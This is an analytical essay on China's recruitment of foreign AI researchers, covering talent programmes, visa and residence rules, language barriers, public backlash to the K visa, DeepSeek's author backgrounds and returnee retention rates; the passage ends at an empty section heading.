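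Cities and provinces run their own programmes, and their published results rarely show how many foreigners came. 苏 describes the 3551 talent plan in Optics Valley, a technology district in Wuhan. The plan selects recipients through an international start-up competition and supports them with grants, investment and loans. Over ten years the competition drew more than 5,600 projects, of which more than 430 set up in the district. Those projects raised over 2 billion yuan in equity, or somewhat under 5 million each on average. These figures don't distinguish projects led by Chinese returnees from those led by foreigners.

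沈 gives figures for people, but they have a similar problem. In Lingang, a part of Shanghai's free-trade zone that he presents as a model, more than half of the high-level recruits have "foreign nationality or an overseas background", and the second category includes returnees. He reports that "high-level overseas talent" makes up 20% of the staff at a Shenzhen institute for AI and robotics, but that label usually includes returnees too. If all of these staff were foreigners, their share would be about seven times the foreign-educated share that Carnegie's data imply for China as a whole.

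One of 沈's figures covers only foreigners. Lingang issued them 306 work permits in 2024, and the number of foreigners holding permits there rose by 12.9%, from a very small base. The permits cover every occupation, so only a fraction can have gone to AI researchers.

### What the Thousand Talents Plan achieved

The Thousand Talents Plan, China's best-known talent programme, began in 2008. The Communist Party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, launched it to bring back established scientists and entrepreneurs, most of them Chinese-born. Recruits received 1 million yuan, and employers and local governments often added more. The Young Thousand Talents programme, a separate strand for researchers aged 40 or under, followed within a few years. It gave each recruit 500,000 yuan personally and 1 million to 3 million yuan for research.

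From 2011, the plan's strand for foreigners offered non-Chinese experts 1 million yuan for themselves, and scientists could get a further 3 million to 5 million for research. A foreign professor could therefore receive up to 6 million yuan from the central government alone, more than a young returnee. China has thus offered foreigners money on this scale before, and the small number of foreign-educated researchers there today partly reflects what those offers achieved.

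In an early study of the plan, *Can China Bring Back the Best?* (2013), David Zweig and Huiyao Wang concluded that even among Chinese scientists, many of the most accomplished were willing to come only part time. They kept their posts abroad and spent some months of the year in China. Host universities still gained prestige and contacts, but few of these scientists moved their laboratories to China.

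The most careful evaluation of the younger group is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, published in *Science* in January 2023. It examines how good the early recruits were as scientists before they moved and whether moving made them more productive.

Among scientists who received an offer, those who accepted were strong researchers but, as a group, fell short of the very top. Those who declined tended to have better records and more secure positions abroad. This is what one would expect if the offer was worth most to people who had not yet won a permanent post or a large grant where they were.

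Shi and his colleagues also compared the returnees with similar scientists who had stayed overseas. After the move, the returnees published more, mainly as last author, the position that in many sciences goes to the head of the laboratory. Shi and his colleagues attributed the gain to bigger budgets and larger teams, so the programme seems to have worked by letting young scientists run their own groups sooner than they could have in the US or Europe.

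The comparison is good, but it was not randomised, so people who chose to return may have differed from those who stayed in ways that a publication record does not capture, such as ambition to lead a group. The study also covers science in general, where last authorship and expensive equipment matter more than in much of machine learning. Its subjects were expatriate scientists returning home, so it cannot show whether the same money would persuade foreign scientists to move to China.

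China stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, as American investigators began to look into researchers who had taken part, but it continued recruiting. In August 2023, Reuters reported that a programme called Qiming, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had taken over much of the plan's role. Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home, and it covered sensitive fields such as semiconductors. Reuters's sources said most of the people it selected had studied at leading American universities, which does not show how many were foreign. Qiming does not publish a list of its recruits, so outsiders cannot evaluate it the way Shi and his colleagues evaluated the Thousand Talents Plan.

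Later figures show more AI researchers returning to China, but the cause is unclear. 苏 cites an analysis of Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, which found that the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The talent programmes may have contributed, but Chinese AI companies and universities also grew rapidly over those years and would have drawn people back anyway.

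Foreigners show no comparable rise. By 2022, the Thousand Talents strand for non-Chinese experts had been open for over a decade, though under different names towards the end. That year's sample still included only about 28 foreign-educated researchers in China. The strand recruited in every field and favoured senior people, so it might have brought in eminent chemists and physicists without adding many NeurIPS authors.

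## Why do so few foreign researchers come?

Language and a plentiful supply of Chinese applicants probably do more to keep foreign AI researchers out of China than pay, long hours or censorship. More Chinese researchers are moving back from abroad even though they face the same hours and censorship, while the share of China's top AI researchers with a foreign first degree has stayed at about 3%.

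Nobody seems to have surveyed foreign AI researchers about why they turned China down. The closest study is *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), for which Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or a similar conference where they might move and why. The US was the most popular destination, followed by the UK, Canada, Switzerland and France. Respondents most often gave professional opportunities as a reason for choosing a country, then lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half said immigration policy mattered to them. The survey dates from 2019, when China's AI industry was much weaker, and its questions were about moving in general.

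### Language

Machine learning researchers everywhere read papers, write code and submit to NeurIPS in English. In most Chinese laboratories, a foreigner would also need Mandarin to follow meetings, supervise students, apply for grants and deal with the administration. Someone who depends on colleagues to translate can contribute to a paper but will find it hard to run a group.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says Mandarin's dominance at work is one factor that could deter many people from moving. In The Nation's *China launches new K visa to lure STEM talent* (2025), Michael Feller, a strategist at a Sydney consultancy, argues that Chinese companies would have to offer English-language operations to compete with Silicon Valley for staff. Neither of these informed opinions comes with figures for people who refused a post because of the language.

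Many foreigners who graduate from Chinese universities struggle to stay even though they have learned Mandarin, so language can't be the only obstacle. Another obstacle is that a work permit usually requires two years' work experience.

### Permanent residence and citizenship

Most foreign researchers in China have residence permits tied to their jobs. If the job ends, they and their families may have to leave. This risk worries a professor with children at school much more than a doctoral student.

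The Chongqing government's *Permanent Residence Application Convenience* (2026) sets out the requirements for a permanent residence card. One route requires four consecutive years of work in China and a salary of at least six times the local urban average. The 2024 national average for urban employees outside the private sector was about 124,000 yuan, which would put the threshold at roughly 745,000 yuan ($104,000), and considerably higher in Beijing or Shanghai. A senior engineer at a large AI company could earn that much, but a postdoctoral researcher almost certainly could not. Associate professors can use a separate route with no salary threshold after four years in the post.

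China introduced its green card in 2004 and had granted fewer than 5,000 by 2014, according to The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* (2025). The Nation gives a total of fewer than 10,000 by 2015. Zhang's *China to launch revamped ‘smart’ green card* gives 12,000 for the scheme's first 14 years, about as many as the US grants in five days. The Diplomat's *China Wants to Attract More Young Foreign Talent. Nationalists Don’t* (2025) gives 20,000 by 2020. If these totals are comparable, China granted about 8,000 cards in the two or three years to 2020, a much faster pace than before.

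There is no recent national figure for permanent residence cards issued. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai sees record-high expat accommodation registrations in 2025* (2026) reports that the city had issued more than 10,000 since a new design came out in December 2023. Some of these probably replaced older cards, but permanent residence may now be less rare in Shanghai than the widely quoted national totals suggest.

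Citizenship is even rarer. The 2010 census found only 1,448 naturalised citizens in the whole country. Foreigners can apply if they have close Chinese relatives, have settled in China or have another legitimate reason, though they must give up their old nationality. The Nation overstates the law's restrictions when it writes that people without Chinese ancestry have no route to citizenship.

This evidence shows that settling in China is difficult, but not that the difficulty keeps AI researchers away. Many Indian researchers go to the US, although Indian applicants often wait more than ten years for a green card. The United Arab Emirates grants citizenship to very few foreigners, yet the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which teaches in English and pays well, has recruited most of its professors from abroad. Researchers will apparently accept insecure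 immigration status if the job is good enough and they can do it in a language they know.

### Public opposition

Twice in the past six years, Chinese internet users have attacked a government plan to admit more skilled foreigners. In 2020 the government proposed easier terms for permanent residence, including a rule that would have let people qualify after eight years on three times the average income. According to The Diplomat, users wrote that they would sooner jump off the Great Wall than marry a foreigner. The government withdrew the proposal for revision. The 2004 rules were still in force in March 2026, according to Tropical Hainan's *China's Green Card*, though some articles, including one in The Nation, describe the proposed income rule as if it had taken effect.

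The K visa caused a second outcry. Hardly anyone in China noticed its announcement in August 2025. In late September, when the US imposed its new fee on H-1B visas, Indian news outlets began calling the K visa an alternative. Marketplace's *“China’s H-1B” talent visa gets praise abroad and backlash at home* (2025) traces much of the anger to an Indian news clip that spread on Chinese social media. Related hashtags on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, drew tens of millions of views. Many posts were racist attacks on Indians. Others accused the government of helping spies or giving away jobs.

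Youth unemployment had reached 18.9% that August, and another 12.2 million graduates were entering the job market that year. Many young Chinese people say they need a master's degree or a doctorate to find work, so they resented a visa that requires foreigners to have only a bachelor's degree. The New York Times reports that users called Huiyao Wang a race traitor for praising the visa. Wang runs a research group in Beijing and co-wrote the 2013 study of the Thousand Talents Plan with David Zweig.

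People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the criticism "outlandish" in a commentary that said the K visa did not amount to immigration. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the commentary also dismissed "strange rumours" and assured readers that no immigration crisis would follow. Its argument about labour shortages was poorly received. Marketplace reports that the commentary cited an estimate of 30 million unfilled manufacturing jobs, which some readers took as a plan to import 30 million people. (The Diplomat gives the figure as 3 million, but the larger number matches an old government estimate.) *How should we view China's decision to add K visa?* (2025), a Global Times article reposted by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, also played down what the visa allowed, describing its main purpose as exchange and scientific collaboration.

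This hostility could deter researchers directly, especially Indians, one of the largest groups of foreign researchers in the US. It could also make officials slow to open the routes they have announced. The withdrawn 2020 proposal is good evidence of the second effect. The K visa's slow rollout is weaker evidence, because officials often announce a policy in outline and fill in the rules later. Domino Theory's *China's immigration policy is opening up in theory* quotes Ghulam Ali, a scholar of Asian politics, making this point.

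The K visa and the anger over it came too late to affect the Carnegie count. Public suspicion also extends to Chinese people who have lived abroad. China Daily's *Returnee talent should be welcomed, not scorned* (2025) objects to people who call returning scientists "spies" or accuse them of coming home to retire. Scientists have kept returning anyway, but they have family in China and speak Chinese. A foreigner who meets the same suspicion has less reason to put up with it.

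### Pay, computing power and careers

The best-paid AI jobs are in the US. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers will get such an offer, but the competition raises pay for others. The US also leads in overall AI investment. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026), puts American investment at 23 times China's, though the index probably misses much of what the Chinese state spends.

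Researchers in China also have less access to the best chips, because the US restricts their export. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip restrictions, not money. Someone who wants to train very large models would therefore have a practical reason to prefer an American laboratory.

The American advantage goes beyond money. Denis Simon, a former executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, a joint Chinese-American university near Shanghai, studies scientific exchange between the two countries. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) attributes America's strength to the openness of its system, which brings foreigners in, integrates them and puts them to work. A foreign researcher who arrives at Stanford joins a department where many colleagues are also foreign, and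 if the job goes badly, hundreds of other employers hire foreign researchers. In China, a foreigner would find fewer such employers, and they are less used to having foreign staff.

China's appeal has improved. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* describes China's salaries and relocation packages as competitive. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Damien Ma called the AI industry built by companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "formidable". Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) lists China's larger research budgets among the reasons thousands of Chinese academics are leaving the US. Foreign researchers could use the same laboratories and budgets, but they have not come in comparable numbers.

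A comparison with Europe also suggests that pay and computing power are not the main explanation. European universities pay far less than American AI companies, and few European companies train frontier models. Yet Europe without the UK has more than twice as many foreign-educated top researchers as China, even though China employs almost six times as many top researchers overall. Better jobs in the US help to explain why so many people go there, but not why a researcher from India or Brazil is more likely to move to Europe than to China.

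### Working hours, the internet and politics

Long hours are common at Chinese technology companies. The best-known schedule is "996", 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021, but many companies still expect something close to it. Marketplace also reports that employers prefer younger workers who can do a lot of overtime, which would put off an experienced researcher with a family. But American AI companies are also known for long hours, and some start-ups in San Francisco have adopted 996.

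China blocks Google, including Google Scholar, along with many foreign news sites and social networks. American AI companies add their own restrictions. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a magazine feature, describes an evening class in a Hangzhou living room on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The teacher first had to show the students how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. Since the students managed it, an AI researcher would probably find the restrictions annoying but not prohibitive.

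Political limits are harder to measure. Few machine learning papers touch on subjects that Chinese censors care about, but research on surveillance or on how models answer political questions would be difficult. Other worries concern daily life. The New York Times reports that the government has warned the public about hostile foreign powers and urged people to report possible spies. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the rules in force since September 2026 also allow China to bar entry to foreigners on certain Chinese sanctions lists. Chinese colleagues may have trouble travelling too. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) reports growing restrictions on AI researchers at private companies.

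Zwetsloot and his colleagues found that the political climate was among the reasons researchers gave most often for choosing a country. It probably has some effect in China too, but nobody seems to have measured how large.

### Legal risk at home

An American who joins a Chinese talent programme can lose research funding in the US, and a few scientists have faced prosecution. The Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or grants. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and of tax offences. Other cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

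In *美國對華科技人才制裁政策的演進及前瞻*, a Chinese-language history of US sanctions on scientific and technical talent, 馬蕭蕭 and 孟靄禾 describe how the Biden administration reopened skilled immigration while tightening restrictions on scientific ties with China. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects. Since May 2024, senior researchers applying to the National Science Foundation have had to certify that they do not belong to one. Canada refuses federal grants for work in sensitive fields, including AI, to researchers affiliated with listed institutions, many of them Chinese.

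These rules mainly affect people who want to keep a post at home while working part time in China, which Zweig and Wang found many accomplished scientists preferred. The Carnegie study counts people by their current workplace, so it would probably have counted most of them in the US anyway. Someone who moves to China full time has less to lose at first, but may find it harder to get a job or a grant on returning.

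The Carnegie figures suggest that legal risk is not the main deterrent. If it were, Americans should be much less likely to work in China than people from countries where researchers don't face that risk. About 3.1% of US-origin researchers work in China, compared with about 2.5% of those who took their first degree outside both countries. The comparison is imperfect because the US-origin group includes Chinese citizens who went to American universities and then returned home. Still, researchers from countries such as Vietnam or Brazil have little to fear from American grant rules, and very few of them work in China.

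### Enough Chinese applicants

Chinese employers may not need to look abroad. A laboratory head in Shanghai with a vacancy can expect applications from many strong Chinese graduates who speak the language, need no visa and often come with a recommendation from a former classmate. A foreign applicant would have to be clearly better to justify the extra paperwork.

China already has a large supply of AI researchers. City AM reports that nine of the ten institutions where the most NeurIPS 2025 authors did their undergraduate degrees were Chinese. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek researchers whose affiliations it could establish had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. When Chinese companies recruit abroad, they often look for Chinese researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise,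 politics* describes companies using NeurIPS to meet those who might return.

China's education ministry estimates that fields such as advanced manufacturing and AI need tens of millions more qualified workers, according to The New York Times. Most of those vacancies would be for technicians and engineers, so the top laboratories could still have more applicants than positions. A recruitment specialist quoted in Domino Theory said of China's interest in foreigners, "They only want the good ones."

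The supply of local candidates can't alone explain a share as low as 2.8%, when random hiring would produce 43%. Supply and language together explain it better. A laboratory with plenty of local candidates has no reason to start working in English, and as long as it works in Chinese, few foreigners can do the job.

### Who has moved, and why

Some eminent foreign scientists have moved to China recently. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work he did in the US, joined Tsinghua University in 2026 to lead a new AI-driven research centre. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes him, but most of the others it lists are Chinese scientists going home. Two of them work on AI: Ling Haibin, who moved to Westlake University in Hangzhou, and Liang Jie, a computer vision specialist.

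Scientists on the list cited a lack of funding in the West among their reasons for leaving, along with the difficulty Chinese academics have in getting to lead projects there. The second reason would not apply to non-Chinese researchers. KEYT, a Californian television station, likewise describes most of the scientists leaving the US for China as part of a "reverse brain drain".

Lieber moved to Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025. His conviction had ended his career at Harvard, so American legal action probably pushed him towards China. Caucher Birkar, an Iranian-born mathematician who won a Fields Medal while working in Britain, joined Tsinghua in 2021. Universities can work around most obstacles for people this famous by giving them a centre to run, English-speaking assistants and help with residence status.

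Young machine learning researchers get much less help than elite ones. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, expects this divide to widen. Li says elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

Some less famous people are interested. The Nation quotes Edward Hu, an immigration consultant in Shanghai, who said enquiries about the K visa rose by more than 30% between August and early October 2025. The enquiries came from India, Southeast Asia, Europe and the US. An enquiry costs nothing, and Hu's firm sells visa services, so the figure is weak evidence that many enquirers would move.

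### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's universities and AI companies recruit widely from abroad and work in English. A foreigner with a job offer can apply for an Employment Pass, and very high earners and outstanding researchers can get a five-year pass that isn't tied to an employer. The government grants permanent residence to about 35,000 people a year and citizenship to more than 20,000, in a country of six million.

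Singapore has some of the obstacles that people blame for China's low numbers. The government restricts protest and political speech, though less than China does. Resentment of immigration hurt the ruling party badly in the 2011 election, and the government then tightened its rules on foreign workers. These conditions evidently don't stop foreign researchers from coming when the work is in English and they have a reasonable chance of settling.

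Comparing China with Singapore can't show which of Singapore's advantages matters most, because the two countries differ in several ways at once. Singapore also has too few graduates of its own to fill its laboratories, so its employers have to recruit abroad.

South Korea helps to separate the explanations:

| | China | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main working language | Mandarin | Korean | English |
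| Permanent residence for skilled foreigners | Rare | Available | Common |
| Limits on the internet and political speech | Severe | Few | Moderate |
| Risk to US funding from joining a talent programme | High | Low | Low |
| Supply of local researchers | Very large | Medium | Small |

South Korea shares few of China's political and legal obstacles, but its laboratories work mostly in Korean. Relative to its domestic supply of researchers, it draws barely more foreign-educated researchers than China does. Language and hiring through local networks therefore seem to be enough to keep numbers low, even without censorship or American prosecutions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the South Korean estimate is only about 35 people and South Korea has fewer leading AI companies than China.

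### Ranking the explanations

From the strongest evidence to the weakest, the order is roughly this:

1. Local supply. Counts of graduates and the hiring pattern at DeepSeek support it directly, but employers' reasons for not recruiting abroad are an inference.
2. Language. The comparisons with South Korea and Singapore both point to it, though nobody has measured how many candidates it puts off.
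3. Careers in the US. Researchers themselves rank professional opportunities first, which helps to explain America's lead over China but not Europe's.
4. Permanent residence and citizenship. Official figures establish how rare they have been. Abu Dhabi's success in recruiting suggests that they are not decisive.
5. Public opposition. It stopped the 2020 residence reform, but its effect on individual researchers is unknown.
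6. Legal risk. The rules are real and well documented, but people they do not cover stay away too.
7. Working hours, internet restrictions and political limits. For these there is only opinion and anecdote, apart from the general finding that researchers care about the political climate.

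## Where do China's AI researchers come from instead?

About four in five of the top AI researchers working in China earned all their degrees there. Roughly one in seven went abroad for graduate study and came back, and about 3% earned their first degree abroad.

The first two shares are estimates that combine two counts of NeurIPS 2025 authors. According to City AM, The Economist found that nearly 70% of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, and around three-fifths had continued their studies there. Most of the ten-point difference probably consists of people who studied abroad and returned. Ten per cent of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers in the Carnegie sample would be about 600 returnees, or about five for each of the 118 arrivals with a foreign first degree.

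苏 cites an analysis that leads to a similar number. It found that 28% of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees worked in China in 2025. If two-fifths of the Carnegie group studied abroad, 28% of those who did would be about 660 people. The two results may rest on the same data, so their agreement is only weak support. Both also miss people who earned all their degrees in China but worked abroad for a few years.

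### Two counts of the same conference

The Economist found that 51% of the authors started out in China, while the Carnegie study found 57%. Differences in sampling could explain the gap. Carnegie's figure is too high if Chinese-educated authors fill in their OpenReview profiles more thoroughly than others do.

The Economist instead drew a random sample of 600 papers. That gives prolific authors more weight, because someone with six accepted papers has six chances of selection. The sampled papers had more than six authors each, while the whole conference had 4.4 different people per paper. Many of the most prolific authors run laboratories and entered the field when it had fewer Chinese graduates, so giving them more weight would probably lower The Economist's figure.

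Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Economist's sample of almost 4,000 authors has a margin of error of about two percentage points, or perhaps three because co-authors often come from the same country. If The Economist traced most of its authors, its figure is probably more accurate.

The disagreement hardly affects the share of Chinese graduates who stay, but it does affect China's share of all top researchers. City AM gives 37% and Carnegie gives 41%, mostly because City AM starts from a lower figure.

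### More graduates are staying

The Carnegie Endowment reports that China's retention rate rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. China overtook Europe (60%) but still trailed South Korea (77%) and the US (89%).

Sheehan and Zhuang give a figure of 37% for 2019, which the table shows beside the later results. The 2022 and 2025 figures for the US and other countries come from the Carnegie study's underlying counts, and rounding affects the totals.

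| Where Chinese-origin researchers worked or studied | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| United States | 56% | 32% | 21% |
| Other countries | 7% | 12% | 10% |

The 2019 column is less reliable than the others. It covers only about 200 Chinese-origin researchers, so its margin of error is around seven points, and it classifies them by their institution's home country. But The Economist's data suggest a similar level for 2019. City AM reports that the share who remained in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, which puts the 2019 figure below 35%.

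China's retention rate includes researchers who may still leave. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. A doctoral student in Shanghai, for example, raises the rate today but may lower it in two years by taking a job in London.

### Jobs at home or barriers abroad?

Ma and Yang think the rise is probably due to Chinese graduates finding jobs more easily in the country's booming AI industry and to tighter visa restrictions that make it harder for them to go to the US. They cite a 2020 presidential order that suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. It applies to those with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian organisations share technology with the armed forces.

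Between 2022 and 2025, the share of graduates working in the US fell by a third, while the share in other foreign countries barely changed, so the people who might once have gone to the US mostly stayed in China. This pattern fits a combination of better jobs in China and American barriers. Better jobs alone should have reduced the share in every foreign country, and American barriers alone should have sent more graduates to places like Britain, Canada and Singapore.

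The evidence is too weak to show how much each contributed. Only about 170 people in the 2022 sample had gone to a third country, so chance could hide a modest rise or fall. Researchers also face barriers other than visas. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, but also searches of electronic devices at the border, and they cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

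The timing gives some support to the explanation that travel and visa barriers kept researchers in China. The retention rate rose by about 20 points between 2019 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic travel bans and the 2020 visa order, and by 12 points over the next three years. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not yet exist in 2022, but large Chinese technology companies were already hiring AI researchers, so jobs could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

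Neither explanation accounts for a change in who gets published. The retention rate covers only people with NeurIPS papers, and Chinese universities now produce far more of those papers. If a department at Zhejiang University had become stronger since 2019, a student there who would have stayed in China anyway might be in the 2025 sample when a similar student was missing from the 2019 one. The retention rate would then rise even though nobody's plans had changed.

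The number of Chinese-origin researchers in the US suggests that this effect is large. Their share of the sample fell from almost 15% in 2022 to 12% in 2025, but the conference more than doubled in size. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, about 80% more Chinese-origin researchers worked in the US in 2025 than in 2022. The number working in China more than tripled.

A comparison between universities would be a better test of the visa explanation. The 2020 order should have affected graduates of universities with close military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, more than graduates of Fudan or Peking University. If visas were an important cause, retention should have risen faster among graduates of the military-linked universities. The Carnegie data include first-degree institutions, so Ma and Yang could probably check this.

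### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a Chinese AI company that relies on domestic talent. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this reliance when it describes the company's breakthrough model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China".

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4.

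| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston write that most of their findings have become more pronounced since 2025. But as the company grew, the share of authors with purely Chinese careers fell slightly and the share with American ties rose.

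The number of untraced authors also rose, from 22 to 85. The share of authors with purely Chinese careers would be 65% if it included all 85 and 41% if it included none of them. The higher end is more likely, because people with no public record are often young engineers who have not worked anywhere else.

Foreign experience is more common among the company's core researchers. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with American ties are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, though a few famous papers can greatly raise an average.

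In the 2025 study, Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of authors with US ties had spent just one year in the United States. That is long enough for an exchange or a research visit but not for a doctorate, so many of them trained mainly in China and added some experience abroad.

The author lists also include people outside the company. The Hoover Institution reported that 15 of the 201 authors had American employers in 2025. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that 89% had held at least one Chinese affiliation. The remaining 11%, about 22 people, could include foreigners, but also Chinese citizens who left before university or collaborators who never moved to China.

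Seventy per cent of the internationally mobile authors in the update ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston treat this as a sign that America has trouble keeping the people it trains, but it is weak evidence because everyone in the study had written a paper with a Chinese company. The sample therefore leaves out nearly all the Chinese researchers who settled at Google or Stanford, and it can't be used to estimate how likely a Chinese researcher in the US is to go home.

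### How many return?

Sheehan and Zhuang avoided that problem by starting with 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, only ten had moved to Chinese institutions, and 87 were still at American ones. Most of the 87 have established careers, 41 at companies and 40 as professors, while six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. The ten who moved include five professors at leading Chinese universities, two start-up founders and two people in leading roles at technology companies, so a small number of returnees can matter a good deal to Chinese AI.

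Because the sample is only 100 people, the true rate of return over six years could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even at 18%, most of them would stay in the US. Sheehan and Zhuang note that around 90% of the Chinese researchers who came for doctorates have historically stayed long term, so 87% is a small change.

The decline in the share of Chinese graduates who stay in the US is clearer across science and engineering as a whole. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the US five years later. For more recent graduates, the figure was about 83% as of 2023, which means the share who leave has roughly doubled.

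### The wave of returns in the 2026 press

Newspapers described a much larger movement in 2026. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were returning to China and called this a reversal. In November, 凤凰网 summarised a Bloomberg article and wrote that China's AI talent was returning home in large numbers.

Several of these accounts feature Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) describes the US opportunities he turned down after finishing his doctorate in 2019. His former supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. Yang is one of the ten people Sheehan and Zhuang found at Chinese institutions. His success made returning to China more attractive to others, but he moved back years before the supposed wave.

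凤凰网's main example, an entrepreneur it calls 郭轶辰, is an odd fit for a story about returning to China. He moved to Singapore three years ago, founded a company there that builds websites with AI, and spends half his time in Beijing. His first degree is from Berkeley, so the Carnegie study would class him as US-origin if he published at NeurIPS.

The article also cites education ministry figures showing that 570,600 Chinese students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back. Most of those who came back had left in earlier years, so the figures do not mean that 94% of students return. They also cover every subject and include many students on one-year master's courses, who were always less likely to settle abroad than students spending five years on a doctorate.

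Times Higher Education counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists, from many fields, who left American posts for China in 2026. Thousands of Chinese scientists work in the US, so a dozen departures can make news every month without changing the overall rate much.

The press accounts and the follow-up are easier to reconcile if people mostly return soon after finishing their studies. The 2019 group had six years to get jobs, houses and green cards. New graduates have less to give up, and judging by Su's figures, more of them now go home.

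Even so, graduates who return from abroad explain less of the rise in China's retention rate than those who stay. 苏 puts the share of those abroad who return at 12% in 2019 and 28% in 2025. If three-quarters of China's graduates had gone abroad to study, that increase would have raised the retention rate by 12 points. If two-fifths had gone, it would have added about six. The retention rate has actually risen by more than 30 points since 2019.

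### Why people go back and what they bring

Family and career prospects come up repeatedly in individual accounts. 凤凰网 mentions a researcher who lived apart from his wife while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then returned to join Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer. "I came back for my wife," he said on a podcast. 郭轶辰 also wanted to be near his family, and found that Chinese investors, customers and local governments valued his American record more than Silicon Valley investors did.

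Founders may have an additional reason to leave the US. 凤凰网 cites a 2013 study in the Journal of Applied Psychology that found entrepreneurs with a non-native accent were less likely to get funding in the US than similar native speakers. The study is old and not about AI. It could help explain why some founders leave, but it does not apply to researchers who want salaried jobs.

Outside AI, returnees seem to have helped colleagues who stayed in China. In the study behind the Stanford brief, Shihang Ru and three co-authors examined papers in selective chemistry, physics, life science and general science journals, and counted 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. When a scientist in China first published with a returnee, their citation-based quality score rose by about 8% that year and 15% three years later.

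Ru and colleagues studied people who already had co-authors outside China, so the gain probably reflects more than foreign contact in general. It might still reflect returnees choosing to work with scientists who were already improving. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and weak or absent in the life sciences, so AI researchers may not see the same benefit.

A foreign degree does not seem to help much at the top of Chinese science. *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026) describes a study by Jianan Huang, Cong Cao and Hong Liu of 3,534 members of China's scientific academies from 1905 to 2023. By 2023, more than 82% of the elite scientists in the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had earned their highest degree in China. Huang, Cao and Liu see a worrying tendency to undervalue foreign education,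 but they also credit the improvement in Chinese universities.

This does not contradict the rise in returnees. Scientists usually join an academy late in their careers, so most members took their degrees decades before the AI boom. Personal connections also affect who gets in. Udesky cites earlier research finding that sharing a hometown with a selection committee member raised a candidate's chance of election by 39%. About three-quarters of members had done full-time research overseas, so many members with Chinese doctorates also had experience abroad, like some of DeepSeek's authors.

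Publishing expectations have also changed for some returnees. Gi-Wook Shin, a sociologist at Stanford, told Udesky that his former students once needed papers in leading Western journals to win promotion in China, but that over the past five to seven years they have come under pressure to publish in Chinese as well. For an AI researcher, that might mean extra work with little benefit, because the field's main conferences use English.

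### Keeping researchers in China

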